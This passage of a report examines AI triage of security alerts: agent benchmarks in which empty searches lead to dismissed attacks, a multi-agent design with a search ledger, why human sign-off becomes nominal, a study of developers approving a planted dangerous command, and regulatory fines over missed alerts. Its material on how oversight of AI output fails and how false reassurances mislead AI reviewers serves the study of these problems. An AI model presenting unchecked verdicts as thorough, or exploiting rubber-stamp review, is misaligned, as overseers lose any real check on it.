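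The other paper, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, reports that a better confidence display cut missed attacks from 27,400 to 77 with one of its two detection models. The paper simulated analysts with fixed rules applied to a public set of network records. The rule for the ordinary display escalated an alert if the model's estimated chance of an attack was at least 50%, while the rule for the improved display used a threshold of about 9%. Lowering the threshold almost inevitably reduces missed attacks, and false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. The paper leaves its planned test on 40 people to future work, so it has no evidence about how a display changes a person's decisions.

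The rule behind the 9% is still helpful for interpreting a score. Let p be the chance that an alert is a real attack, M the cost of missing one and F the cost of a false alarm. Dismissing the alert costs p × M on average, and escalating it costs (1 − p) × F. Escalation is cheaper when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for sending an alert to a person is 1 ÷ 11, or about a 9% chance of an attack. An alert that the AI calls benign with 90% confidence should go to a person, because the remaining 10% is above the threshold.

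This works only if the AI's confidence is calibrated, meaning that 90% of the alerts it calls benign with 90% confidence are benign. Confidence scores are often badly calibrated. Even a calibrated score can be far too high for a particular alert if the evidence of the attack is in a log the AI never searched.

### The searches nobody made

Tsegai and colleagues tested AI agents on ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark of replayed logs. In most tests of this kind, the agent receives the relevant evidence along with the question. In ALERT-BENCH, the agent has to find the evidence itself, so the benchmark can show what happens when an agent looks in the wrong place.

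The five common designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. They are the single-pass agent, ReAct, a design that takes a majority vote of three ReAct investigations, and two that investigate and then review their own conclusions, one by criticising them and the other by asking itself questions to check them. When their searches returned nothing, the single-pass design dismissed 80% of attack alerts and the other four each dismissed at least 88%.

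When at least one search returned records, the two agents escalated similar shares of attack alerts (72.4% for the single-pass agent and 69.7% for ReAct). ReAct missed more attacks overall largely because it found no records at all far more often. An analyst who compared only the agents' reasoning would therefore miss the main reason for the gap.

Across the five designs in this test, the agents found no records and dismissed the alert in 18.8% of attack investigations and 18.3% of harmless ones. A dismissal based on empty searches was therefore no sign that an alert was harmless. Analysts would seldom learn this from experience, because nearly all the alerts in a normal queue are harmless, so such dismissals are almost always right.

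The agent writes its report from what it retrieved, so a fluent report hides a missing search. Suppose the report on the machine account includes the sentence "No other suspicious activity found for this account." That could be true of the one log and the one hour that the agent searched. An analyst who checks the sentence against the search result will find that they match, and a screenshot of the result will be genuine. To find the problem, she has to check which log, account name and hours the agent searched, and know where else an intruder would have left traces.

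Some analysts in the university SOC checked how the AI had reached its verdict. One asked whether the Companion had checked Microsoft Defender, another security tool. Another worked out that a search had found nothing because it covered only one kind of log. In a third message, an analyst asked for a longer time window. On at most nine of the 108 tickets, an analyst told the AI that it had skipped a step, got something wrong or searched too narrowly. Analysts may have run further searches themselves without telling it.

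Analysts could also influence the searches in advance by writing their own instructions for which tools the agent should use first and when it should abandon a line of inquiry. An analyst who has set the procedure knows which searches to expect, so she may be more likely to notice when one is missing. Median draft reuse was 98.2% on tickets with personal instructions and 69.8% with the original default. But reuse also reached 94.2% after the researchers revised only the report's layout, so the high figure may mean that analysts liked the format, not that they had checked the work.

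An agent's check of its own work can't replace an analyst's review of its searches. In ALERT-BENCH, the design that criticised its own conclusions corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones, and the design that asked itself questions corrected 25 but reversed 132. A description of such a self-check in a report is therefore a poor reason to trust the verdict. Attackers can also influence the data an AI reads, which is another reason for a reviewer not to rely on the AI's account of that data.

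### Demanding more evidence for a dismissal

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA to stop agents from treating an empty search as proof that the activity was harmless. Its investigating agent requests searches, and ordinary software runs them and records each one in a ledger. Each entry shows whether the search returned records, ran but found nothing, or failed. The investigating agent must cite ledger entries to support its verdict. A second agent then challenges the verdict, and a third decides.

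The deciding agent needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert. It can dismiss the alert if it has evidence of a harmless explanation or if the investigation was complete enough to justify closing it. If something important is missing, the agent can specify what it is and order another round of searches.

AIDA had a low miss rate of 3.1%, but it escalated 18.4% of all alerts to people, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five common designs. Nearly all of the extra alerts were real attacks, since only 12 of the roughly 230 that AIDA escalated were harmless. Unlike the common designs, AIDA made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one.

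The system probably caught more attacks because of how the investigator searched and weighed evidence, not because the deciding agent reviewed its verdicts. The investigator's instructions were to try other searches when the first ones found little, and not to treat the absence of related events as a sign that an alert was benign. In the main test, the deciding agent overruled the investigator 31 times, each time correctly dismissing a harmless alert that the investigator had wanted to escalate. It caught no additional attacks and never ordered a second round of investigation. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the investigator alone and the full system each caught 50, but the investigator alone raised five false alarms and the full system raised one.

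The benchmark also contains a narrow mix of attacks. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 attack alerts that came from web scans but only one of the other five. The instructions given to AIDA include a warning that a scan may leave no evidence beyond the alert itself. This advice is sensible, and it suits this test particularly well. Tsegai and colleagues had also refined the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same simulated attack. On a second simulated attack, which included password cracking and data theft, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. This is encouraging, but 20 alerts are too few to show how well it handles any one type of attack.

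The alert it missed shows the limits of letting AI agents check each other. The alert was part of a scan that tried many web addresses on the same server. The investigator searched for the exact address in the alert, which appeared only once, so the search found only the original alert. The other two agents worked from the same ledger and reached the same conclusion. A search for the visitor's other requests might have revealed the scan, but none of the three agents asked for one.

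An AI reviewer may also check reassurances less carefully than warnings. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models look for security flaws in code with the help of notes from a code-analysis program, some of which had been made false. Notes that falsely claimed a safety check was present reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that falsely claimed a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models searched for the check and found it, which they had no reason to do when told it was present.

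Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Having them verify each claim in a separate step raised one model's accuracy under false reassurance by 12 points, but a second model's gain was smaller and not statistically significant. The experiment used code, and the models were given the whole function, whereas a reviewer of an alert may need logs that nobody has retrieved. Even so, Liu and Gao's results suggest that a SOC using a second AI to check dismissals should have it test each reassuring claim separately and let it run its own searches.

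AIDA's ledger could make a human reviewer's job easier because it lists searches that failed or found nothing as well as those that succeeded. An analyst could read that list before the verdict and consider which log she would have searched first. Tsegai and colleagues have not tested whether analysts with the ledger reverse more wrong dismissals, and they leave that to future work.

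## How much work sign-off makes, and when it becomes nominal

Checking which searches an AI made and which it should have made takes minutes per alert, but a SOC with many alerts and few analysts has only seconds for each. A manager can work out in advance whether a sign-off policy will leave analysts enough time for this check.

### Adding up the hours

The work of sign-off consists of reviewing dismissals and escalations, writing up each ticket, and reinvestigating alerts when an analyst reverses the AI. The daily total in minutes is

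D × (t + n) + E × (u + n) + R × v

where D is the number of dismissals and E the number of escalations, t and u are the minutes an analyst spends reviewing one of each, n is the minutes of documentation per ticket, R is the number of verdicts that analysts reverse, and v is the minutes of rework that each reversal causes.

Suppose three analysts with seven working hours each must approve 10,000 dismissals a day. Together they have 1,260 minutes, or 7.6 seconds for each dismissal, if they do nothing else and documentation takes no time. At four words a second, an analyst could read about 30 words before approving, but the reason field alone in Elastic's reports can contain 50.

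The fastest analyst in the university field study described in the previous section took a median of 7.6 minutes per ticket. At that pace, the three analysts could review about 166 of the day's 10,000 dismissals, or 1 in 60. Reviewing all of them would take 181 analysts.

The median overstates the analyst's effort. Banstola and colleagues timed each ticket from when the analyst loaded it into the AI until the analyst closed it, so the time includes the AI's work and any interruptions, such as another alert or the end of a shift. But the other two main users had medians of 9.9 and 20.6 minutes, and all three chose which tickets to bring to the AI. Even if a proper review took one minute, the team could review only 1,260 dismissals, about an eighth of the queue.

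The AI did save these analysts time. The fastest one had estimated that a usual ticket took about 15 minutes by hand, and Banstola and colleagues put the saving for the three main users at 30% to 50%. The comparison is rough because it sets a measured time that includes interruptions against an analyst's own estimate of working time. If the AI halved the time per ticket, the team in the illustration could review 166 alerts a day instead of 84, which is still far short of 10,000.

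If analysts spent 20 seconds per ticket noting what they had checked, the notes alone would take 56 hours for 10,000 tickets, and the team has only 21 hours in the day. At this volume, the SOC has time only for notes that software writes.

Rework discourages analysts from reversing dismissals, because each reversal creates work for them or a colleague, while an approval requires nothing further from them. If the analysts reversed just 1% of the dismissals, they would reopen 100 tickets, which would take nearly 13 hours at 7.6 minutes each. Approving a wrong dismissal creates much more work, but it comes later and usually falls to the people who respond to the incident.

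### False alarms use the same hours

The illustration has so far left out escalations, which analysts would normally handle first. The next table adds them, again at 7.6 minutes each. It assumes that 9% of escalations are real attacks, as in the invented example at the start of the report.

| Escalations a day | Hours spent on all escalations | Hours spent on false ones | Time left for each of 10,000 dismissals |
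|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.6 seconds |
| 50 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 5.3 seconds |
| 100 | 12.7 | 11.5 | 3.0 seconds |
| 200 | 25.3 | 23.1 | None |

At 200 escalations a day, the false ones alone would take more hours than the team has. The analysts would have to rush the escalations, leave some unopened, or approve the AI's dismissals without looking. The last option is the most tempting, because a dismissed alert is much less likely to be an attack than an escalated one.

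An agent that escalates more readily increases this load. At 7.6 minutes each, the roughly 2,660 false escalations calculated earlier for the AWS agent would keep 48 analysts busy. The time a SOC's analysts have for dismissals therefore depends on the number of false escalations as well as the number of dismissals.

### How many alerts SOCs receive

The two SANS surveys from 2026 are a good starting point for real workloads, although they cover how SOCs measure work more than how many alerts arrive. Crowley found that the number of incidents handled has been the most commonly reported measure for ten years, and that 70% of respondents now use it. It is also the main measure used to set SOC budgets. Crowley objects that it shows how busy a SOC is, but not whether the SOC caught the right threats.

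Most figures for alert volume come from companies that sell to SOCs, or from research they sponsor. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), sponsored by TandemTrace, calculates that a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts, working without breaks, to give each alert ten minutes. It also cites the 2025 SANS SOC survey for the claim that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated.

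TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports on a study sponsored by Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security teams. The study found an average of 4,330 alerts a day and seven staff to handle them, who investigated 37%. That would be about 1,600 alerts a day, or 229 per person, which leaves under two minutes per alert in a seven-hour day. Either software did much of the investigating, or staff did little more than glance at many of the alerts.

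Prophet Security, which sells AI triage, commissioned a survey of 250 IT and security professionals that gives a different picture. Its report, *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day, but a few very large ones pull the mean close to 1,000. The mean time for a thorough investigation is about 75 minutes and the median is near 45. At 45 minutes each, the three analysts in the illustration would fill their day with 28 investigations.

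*As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (Davison, 2026) reports that survey respondents leave 28% of alerts uninvestigated. Despite the headline, this is lower than the 40% in Prophet Security's 2025 survey (SecurityInfoWatch, *Prophet Security Report Highlights Urgent Need for AI in SOCs*). AI may have helped, but the company's two surveys probably reached different organisations, which could also explain the difference. In the 2026 survey, 40% of respondents also said their organisation had switched off detection rules, or considered it, because it couldn't investigate the alerts.

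These estimates of the share of alerts left unexamined range from 28% to 63%, and companies that sell AI triage benefit from high estimates. The surveys may also count different things, since one organisation may count every notice from its software as an alert, while another counts only those that reach the ticket queue. The alert volumes still help show where sign-off becomes impossible. The next table assumes that the AI dismisses nearly every alert and that three analysts spend all their time on review.

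| Alerts a day | Basis | Time for each review |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Median in Prophet Security's survey | 12.6 minutes |
| 1,000 | Approximate mean in the same survey | 76 seconds |
| 4,330 | Average in Crogl's study | 17 seconds |
| 10,000 | Illustration | 7.6 seconds |

At the median volume, three analysts could examine every dismissal properly, so the claim that nobody can review everything is wrong for many organisations. Large organisations may also have far more staff. Prophet Security found that 22% of SOCs have over 100 analysts, and 100 analysts would have 4.2 minutes for each of 10,000 dismissals. Analysts run short of time in SOCs that have a large organisation's alert volume but few staff, and these include the SOCs with the strongest reason to buy AI triage.

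### The work of checking the AI

It is harder to find out how many hours people spend verifying AI output, but there is survey data on how often it misleads them. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), which polled 536 security and IT practitioners, reports that about two-thirds said an AI security tool had sent their team in the wrong direction in the past year.

| Times misled in the past year | Share of respondents |
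|---|---|
| Never | 32% |
| 1–5 | 23% |
| 6–10 | 20% |
| 11–20 | 13% |
| More than 20 | 9% |

Bromiley, who works for Prophet Security, concludes that many teams that adopted AI to cut their workload have acquired "a new error-checking workload alongside the old one". The numbers are only indirect evidence for this, because they measure how many errors people noticed, not how long it took to find them. Even at 20 noticed errors a year, or one every two or three weeks, an analyst might check thousands of correct verdicts between errors, and that checking is also part of the workload.

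Some ways of validating the AI also add labour. Of the respondents, 52% rely on periodic reviews and 41% run AI analyses in parallel with traditional systems, which Bromiley considers the most rigorous real-time comparison. He thinks using human effort to compensate for the AI's unreliability works in the short term but doesn't scale.

Many SOCs would not notice if analysts' checks stopped catching AI errors. While 45% of respondents measure the time and money that AI saves, only 25% track its recall. If analysts began approving everything in five seconds, the measured savings would rise.

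In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human*, Bromiley advises learning how a tool tends to fail and verifying "in proportion to what being wrong costs you". He adds that most teams lack the measurements they would need to develop this instinct.

### Fatigue from supervising AI

Reviewing can also become harder over the day. The main recent study of people who supervise AI is *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by the Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside. It defines "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's cognitive capacity. Of the workers who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it. People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark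 "brain fry," new research finds* (2026).

According to *AI brain fry emerges*, Particle News' summary of the study, workers whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those with less oversight. Workers with brain fry reported 39% more major errors than those without it, and more of them intended to quit (34% compared with 25%).

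The survey can't show that oversight caused any of this. People in demanding jobs may be more tired and also more likely to supervise AI, and exhausted people may remember more of their mistakes. The survey also covered workers in general, and supervising several agents on different projects differs from approving one agent's verdicts all day.

Bedard and colleagues found that using AI to replace routine tasks lowered people's burnout scores but not their mental fatigue. The promise that AI will make an analyst's job less draining by taking over the dull parts may therefore hold only in part. An analyst could feel better about the job and still be too tired by the afternoon to review alerts carefully.

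*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. For a SOC, this could mean an hour of approvals followed by an hour of investigating alerts from scratch, which would also help analysts keep their skills. But in the illustration, each hour an analyst spends away from the queue removes 1/21 of the team's reviewing time.

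### How to recognise nominal sign-off

Sign-off is nominal when analysts record their approval but have little chance of changing a wrong verdict. A SOC can measure how long an analyst takes, how often she reverses the AI, and whether she catches attacks or wrong verdicts planted in the queue as tests, though it can't observe how hard she is thinking.

| Sign | How a SOC would see it | What else could explain it |
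|---|---|---|
| Reviews are too short for the analyst to open the evidence | Time from opening the ticket to approving it, and whether she opened the logs | The alert is familiar, or she read the logs in another tool |
| The overturn rate is near zero | Share of the AI's verdicts that she changes | The AI is almost always right |
| She misses planted tests | Share of the known wrong verdicts that she reverses | The tests are harder than the AI's real mistakes, or too few to judge by |

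The overturn rate is the easiest of these to misread. For dismissals, it equals

q × d + (1 − q) × f

where q is again the share of dismissals that are wrong, d is the catch rate, and f is the share of correct dismissals that the reviewer reverses by mistake.

If 1 dismissal in 10,000 is wrong, a perfect reviewer, with d at 1 and f at 0, would have an overturn rate of 0.01%. She would have about a 90% chance of overturning nothing in 1,000 reviews, and her record would then be the same as that of a colleague who approved all 1,000 without reading them. If 1 dismissal in 20 were wrong, however, the perfect reviewer would overturn about 50, and a record of zero would be strong evidence of nominal sign-off.

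More data helps only up to a point. If 1 in 10,000 dismissals is wrong, a perfect reviewer would have a 95% chance of reversing at least one after about 30,000 reviews, which is nine days' work for each analyst in the illustration. But a SOC has to know the error rate already to work this out, and it can't learn that rate from approvals that may be nominal.

A high overturn rate isn't proof of good reviewing either. When analysts in Bono's phishing trial reversed a dismissal, the dismissal had been wrong only about one time in six.

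Changes in an analyst's acceptance rate are more informative than its level. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests tracking how acceptance rates shift with fatigue. If tickets reach analysts in random order, the AI should be wrong about as often in the afternoon as in the morning. An analyst who reverses 2% of its verdicts in the morning and none in the afternoon has probably changed how she reviews.

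Reviewers can also check work actively and still miss its faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote computer programs. Its code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a plausible fault that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden faults, and many who missed them were highly confident. Some had run only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the fault, while others found evidence of it but misread it.

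The researchers also interviewed 12 regular AI users and found no behaviour that reliably marked good or bad oversight. A long exchange with the AI could consist of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever had failed, and someone who did little might be reading closely. So if a SOC requires analysts to open the logs before approving, they might click more without checking any more carefully.

Planted tests avoid much of this ambiguity because the SOC knows the right answer. One miss means little, since an analyst who catches 54% of wrong dismissals, the rate in Bono's trial, still misses nearly half. Her chance of missing ten in a row is less than 1 in 2,000. If the tests are fair and an analyst misses ten in a row, spends seven seconds on each ticket and almost never reverses anything, it is reasonable to call her sign-off nominal.

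### Developers who approve commands

Programmers who use AI agents face a similar stream of approval requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By itself, this rate is weak evidence that users approve without checking, because most of the commands are probably safe.

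Anthropic therefore commissioned a test in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, or the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

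The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those, or 5%. They did worse on these than on the other commands. If analysts and AI agents tend to miss the same attacks, an analyst's approval will add little protection on the alerts where the SOC needs it. Six is a small number, though, and the testers reviewed the commands without seeing the classifier's verdict.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with the classifier, which is part of its own product. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command couldn't damage anything they cared about. A security analyst is looking for attacks, so they have more reason to be suspicious than the testers did. But the dangerous command was in plain view, whereas the evidence against dismissing an alert may be in a log the analyst hasn't opened.

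Users rejected larger decisions more often, including 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. Many of those rejections may reflect a preference for another approach rather than a discovered mistake, but they suggest that people haven't stopped reading. A SOC might get more thought from an analyst by asking her to approve a rule for closing a type of alert than by asking her to approve 500 closures under it.

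### Doctors who deny claims in batches

At the US health insurer Cigna, the reviewers were senior professionals. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of approved tests and procedures, and flagged claims that didn't match. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds" to sign 50.

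Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000, or roughly 3,000 each working day, close to the 3,333 dismissals that each analyst in the illustration would have to approve. The doctors received monthly scorecards of how fast they cleared these cases. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them.

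A former Cigna medical director later alleged that review speed influenced raises and bonuses, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *What We're Reading*. Cigna denied using the scores to track individual doctors. If her account is right, the doctors had a personal interest in approving quickly, an arrangement that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* advises against.

If the documents' figures are right, sign-off at Cigna was nominal, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, and no planted test is needed to establish that. The example also shows that senior, professionally trained reviewers can still end up giving nominal sign-off when the process leaves them no time to look.

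A company running a SOC has a stronger reason than Cigna had to find out whether its reviews work, because it usually bears much of the cost when it wrongly dismisses an alert. Cigna saved money when a denial stood, even if the denial was wrong, and the patient bore the cost.

Patients also know when an insurer has denied their claim, and they can appeal. About 80% of the denials that Cigna's customers appealed were overturned, according to a lawsuit described in Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal this kind of denial. Even so, appeals gave outsiders some evidence that the reviews were failing, whereas nobody appeals when an AI wrongly dismisses a security alert.

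## Who answers for a dismissed alert that was a real intrusion

Regulators and courts usually hold the employer responsible for a missed alert. An analyst mostly answers to her employer, which can discipline or blame her. This pattern is based on breaches in which people or ordinary software mishandled an alert. A brief search of the web and the news found no publicly documented breach in which an AI had dismissed the relevant alert, though such breaches may have happened without anyone publishing the cause. Camilotti's opinion piece, *AI Governance in the SOC*, treats the first high-profile liability case over AI in a SOC as still to come.

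There are four ways to be held accountable for a wrongly dismissed alert. A regulator can impose a penalty, people harmed by the breach can sue for compensation, an employer can discipline or sack its staff, and executives, colleagues or the press can blame someone without any formal process.

### Fifty-eight hours at Capita

In October 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined the outsourcing company Capita £8 million and its pensions subsidiary £6 million. According to the ICO's *Capita plc and CPSL monetary penalty notice* (2025), an employee's computer downloaded a malicious file at 07:52 on 22 March 2023. At 08:00 Capita's monitoring software raised a high-priority alert, and about 50 minutes later the SOC received a second notice that it was missing its response target. At 12:21 the attacker logged in with a powerful administrator account.

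The SOC isolated the computer at 18:07 on 24 March, 58 hours after the alert, but by then the attacker no longer needed it. Over the following week the attacker stole nearly a terabyte of data, including records on 6.66 million people, and locked Capita's systems with ransomware.

The SOC often had only one analyst per shift, although three would be typical for a company of Capita's size. Its target was to respond to 95% of high-priority alerts within an hour, but since November 2022 it had managed this for fewer than 30%. Senior managers knew about the problem. They had received a proposal to fund improvements in September 2022 and approved it in January 2023, two months before the attack.

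Capita objected that it had set the one-hour target itself and that no law or contract required it. The ICO replied that it had to judge whether Capita's security measures were adequate, including whether Capita carried them out. The ICO also checked 16 other SOC services, whose targets for similar alerts ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged just over one hour.

The same reasoning could apply to a SOC that promises to have an analyst review every AI dismissal. A regulator can compare that promise with what the analysts did, and thousands of five-second approvals would be evidence that the company fell short of it.

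The ICO didn't treat manual work as a safeguard in itself, and criticised Capita for checking the status of alerts by hand. It also criticised Capita for software that failed to raise the alert to the highest priority after identifying two well-known attack tools. Capita said its software had stopped the malicious program automatically, but the ICO noted that Capita hadn't mentioned this in earlier replies and that the program had still run long enough to install both tools. A person still had to isolate the computer, and the only person on shift had a long queue.

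The ICO names no analyst in its account of the missed alert and directs its findings at the companies. According to its *Capita fined 14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), the fine also covered weak controls on administrators' accounts, which had been flagged at least three times before the attack, so it is impossible to say how much of the £14 million was for the alert. The ICO first proposed £45 million and reduced it after Capita's objections and a settlement.

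### A false all-clear at Interserve

The case of the construction group Interserve is a closer parallel to a wrong AI dismissal. According to the ICO's *Interserve Group Limited monetary penalty notice*, an employee opened a phishing email on 1 April 2020 and unknowingly installed malware. A security tool removed some of the files and reported success, so the security team didn't investigate.

The attacker still had access to the employee's computer and took over a server two days later. At the start of May, they compromised 283 systems and encrypted databases holding the details of up to 113,000 current and former employees. Interserve discovered this during routine maintenance.

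The ICO fined Interserve £4.4 million in 2022. It rejected the tool's report as an excuse because Interserve's own standards required the company to find the root cause of an incident and restore affected systems to a safe state. But the failure to meet those standards was one of seven failings, which also included out-of-date operating systems. The ICO accepted that no single failing had necessarily caused the attack or would have justified a fine.

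Security software still marks some threats as resolved when the machine remains infected. The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) reports that the vendor Intezer scanned the memory of machines behind 82,000 alerts and found 2,600 active infections. The customers' security software had already marked 51% of the infected machines as "mitigated".

Interserve knew that malware had reached a computer but wrongly believed it was gone. An AI's benign verdict gives a security team even less warning, because it suggests that there was never an attack. A regulator might therefore forgive a single wrong dismissal more readily than Interserve's mistake. But both fines enforced Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to have a process for regularly testing whether their security measures work, so a regulator would have less reason to forgive a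 company that had never measured how often its AI was wrong.

At Capita, staff took too long to get to an alert, and at Interserve, staff accepted an automated all-clear without checking it. A SOC that requires sign-off on every alert could repeat both failures if its queue is long and its analysts approve every AI verdict.

### When another company watches the alerts

Many companies pay an outside provider to monitor their alerts. The Australian health insurer Medibank used one, and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) has sued Medibank over a 2022 breach that affected 9.7 million people. The OAIC's *AIC v Medibank Private Limited concise statement* (2024) sets out allegations rather than findings, and the case was still undecided in February 2026, according to Mondaq's *Data Privacy And Information Security* (2026).

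The OAIC alleges that an attacker logged in with a password stolen from an IT contractor's employee. On 24 and 25 August 2022, detection software sent alerts about the attacker to the security team's email address, but neither Medibank nor its provider triaged or escalated them properly. They mishandled more alerts over the next seven weeks, while the attacker copied about 520 gigabytes of data. Medibank didn't realise that customers' data had been taken until at least 16 October.

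The OAIC is seeking penalties from Medibank alone, and the provider's name is hidden in the published document. The regulator evidently thinks Medibank kept the duty to protect the data when it hired a provider to watch the alerts.

The document also lists steps that the OAIC thinks Medibank could reasonably have taken, either in full or in a sufficient combination. They include a first-level review of every alert from the detection software, written rules for escalating any that reviewers don't mark as benign, and regular checks of the first-level reviewers' work to catch wrong dismissals. If an AI could do the first-level review, these steps would fit a SOC where the AI closes benign alerts and people check some of its closures. The OAIC doesn't say whether the first-level reviewer has to be a person, and no court has decided the question.

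Regulators can also penalise the provider itself. Article 32 applies directly to processors, which are companies that handle personal data on behalf of others, and the ICO fined Capita's pensions subsidiary as a processor. A monitoring provider that handles clients' logs is usually a processor too, because logs contain names and other personal details.

One missed alert doesn't automatically mean a company has broken the law. In 2026 the Federal Court of Australia ordered the investment firm FIIG to pay a A$2.5 million penalty for failings that included insufficient monitoring of security alerts. Mondaq's *Australian Securities And Investments Commission v FIIG Securities Limited* explains that the court didn't require security to be perfect, and didn't treat the attack alone as proof that FIIG's was inadequate. The court relied instead on years of underinvestment and weaknesses throughout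 the firm's security. A company would have a reasonable defence for a missed attack if it could show that its AI rarely missed them and that it had checked how often it did.

### Who can be sued

People whose data was stolen can also sue. By April 2024, 3,973 of them were suing Capita in the High Court in London. Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation from the company that decided how to use their data, or from a company that handled the data on its behalf. An analyst is neither. English law also generally makes employers liable for their employees' negligence at work, so claimants have little reason to sue the analyst.

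It can be hard for a company to defend such a claim without good records. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a breach doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation holding the data must prove its security was adequate. A SOC might offer its sign-off records as proof, which would help if they showed analysts opening the evidence and sometimes disagreeing with the AI. Records showing one approval every seven seconds would instead help the claimants.

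Companies can't count on keeping their internal findings from claimants. After its breach, Medibank hired the consultancy Deloitte to investigate and later argued that lawyer-client confidentiality protected three of Deloitte's reports. An Australian appeal court let a ruling against Medibank stand because the reports' main purpose had not been to get legal advice (HSF Kramer, *Commercial Litigation Update*, 2026). The argument for confidentiality would be even weaker for a SOC ticket, since analysts write tickets as part of their ordinary work.

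The AI vendor is harder for the public to hold liable. From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive on product liability will apply to software, including AI. Individuals will be able to claim compensation under it for harm such as injury or damaged property, but a company won't be able to claim for the commercial cost of a breach. The company has to rely on its contract with the vendor to recover that cost.

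### What the contracts promise

Camilotti writes that vendors' contracts make the customer liable for an AI's mistakes, but she doesn't quote any. Her claim is consistent with security companies' standard terms, which often disclaim any promise to detect every threat and limit compensation to roughly what the customer paid. She advises customers to negotiate terms that state who is responsible when the AI makes an error on its own.

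Capita also ran a SOC service for other organisations, so its replies to the ICO show a provider's side of such contracts. It said it had no standard position on response times, and that "in some cases there are no contractual SLA response times at all". (An SLA, or service level agreement, sets targets for a service.) Capita added that its internal targets, which it was missing, were often stricter than those in its clients' contracts.

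Even a strict response-time target measures only speed. An AI that wrongly dismisses an alert in 40 seconds still meets a one-hour target. To have a claim over a wrong dismissal, a customer would need a separate contract term on accuracy, such as a limit on the share of test attacks the service may miss.

An employer that requires analysts to sign off on every dismissed alert could weaken its own claim against the vendor of the triage tool. If an analyst approved a wrong dismissal, the vendor can argue that her decision caused the loss. The employer can reply that the vendor designed the approval button for people who have seconds to decide, and advertised the time it would save them. No court appears to have ruled on these arguments.

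### Discipline and blame inside the company

Employers have little reason to announce that they have disciplined a junior analyst and rarely do, so the public record is mostly about executives. The ICO's accounts of the alerts at Capita and Interserve mention no disciplinary action, but there may have been some that was never made public.

The US retailer Target provides an early example of people wrongly dismissing an alert. In late 2013, its security software detected malware that thieves were using to steal customers' card details. Target later said its team had evaluated the activity and decided it didn't warrant immediate follow-up. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, in *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), counted the warnings among the company's missed opportunities to stop the theft. The chief information officer resigned in March 2014, and the chief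 executive left in May.

In 2017, a breach at Equifax, a US credit-rating company, exposed the data of more than 140 million people. The attackers used a known software flaw that Equifax had failed to fix. *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018), a report by the majority staff of the House Oversight Committee, says Equifax sacked a senior technology manager for not forwarding an email about the flaw, although he was one of hundreds of recipients and nobody had told him to forward it. The day after the sacking, the former chief executive told Congress that an individual had failed to pass on the instruction to fix the flaw.

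That is close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, although the manager was senior and the missed message warned about software, not an intruder. An analyst whose name is on an approved ticket would be easier to single out than one of hundreds of people who received a message.

An analyst's legal protection against being sacked depends on the country. In Great Britain, an employee who has worked long enough to qualify can challenge a sacking, and a tribunal will ask whether the employer investigated properly and acted reasonably. An analyst who had to dismiss 600 alerts a shift would have a strong argument that the employer hadn't. Most US employees work "at will", so their employer can generally sack them without proving any fault.

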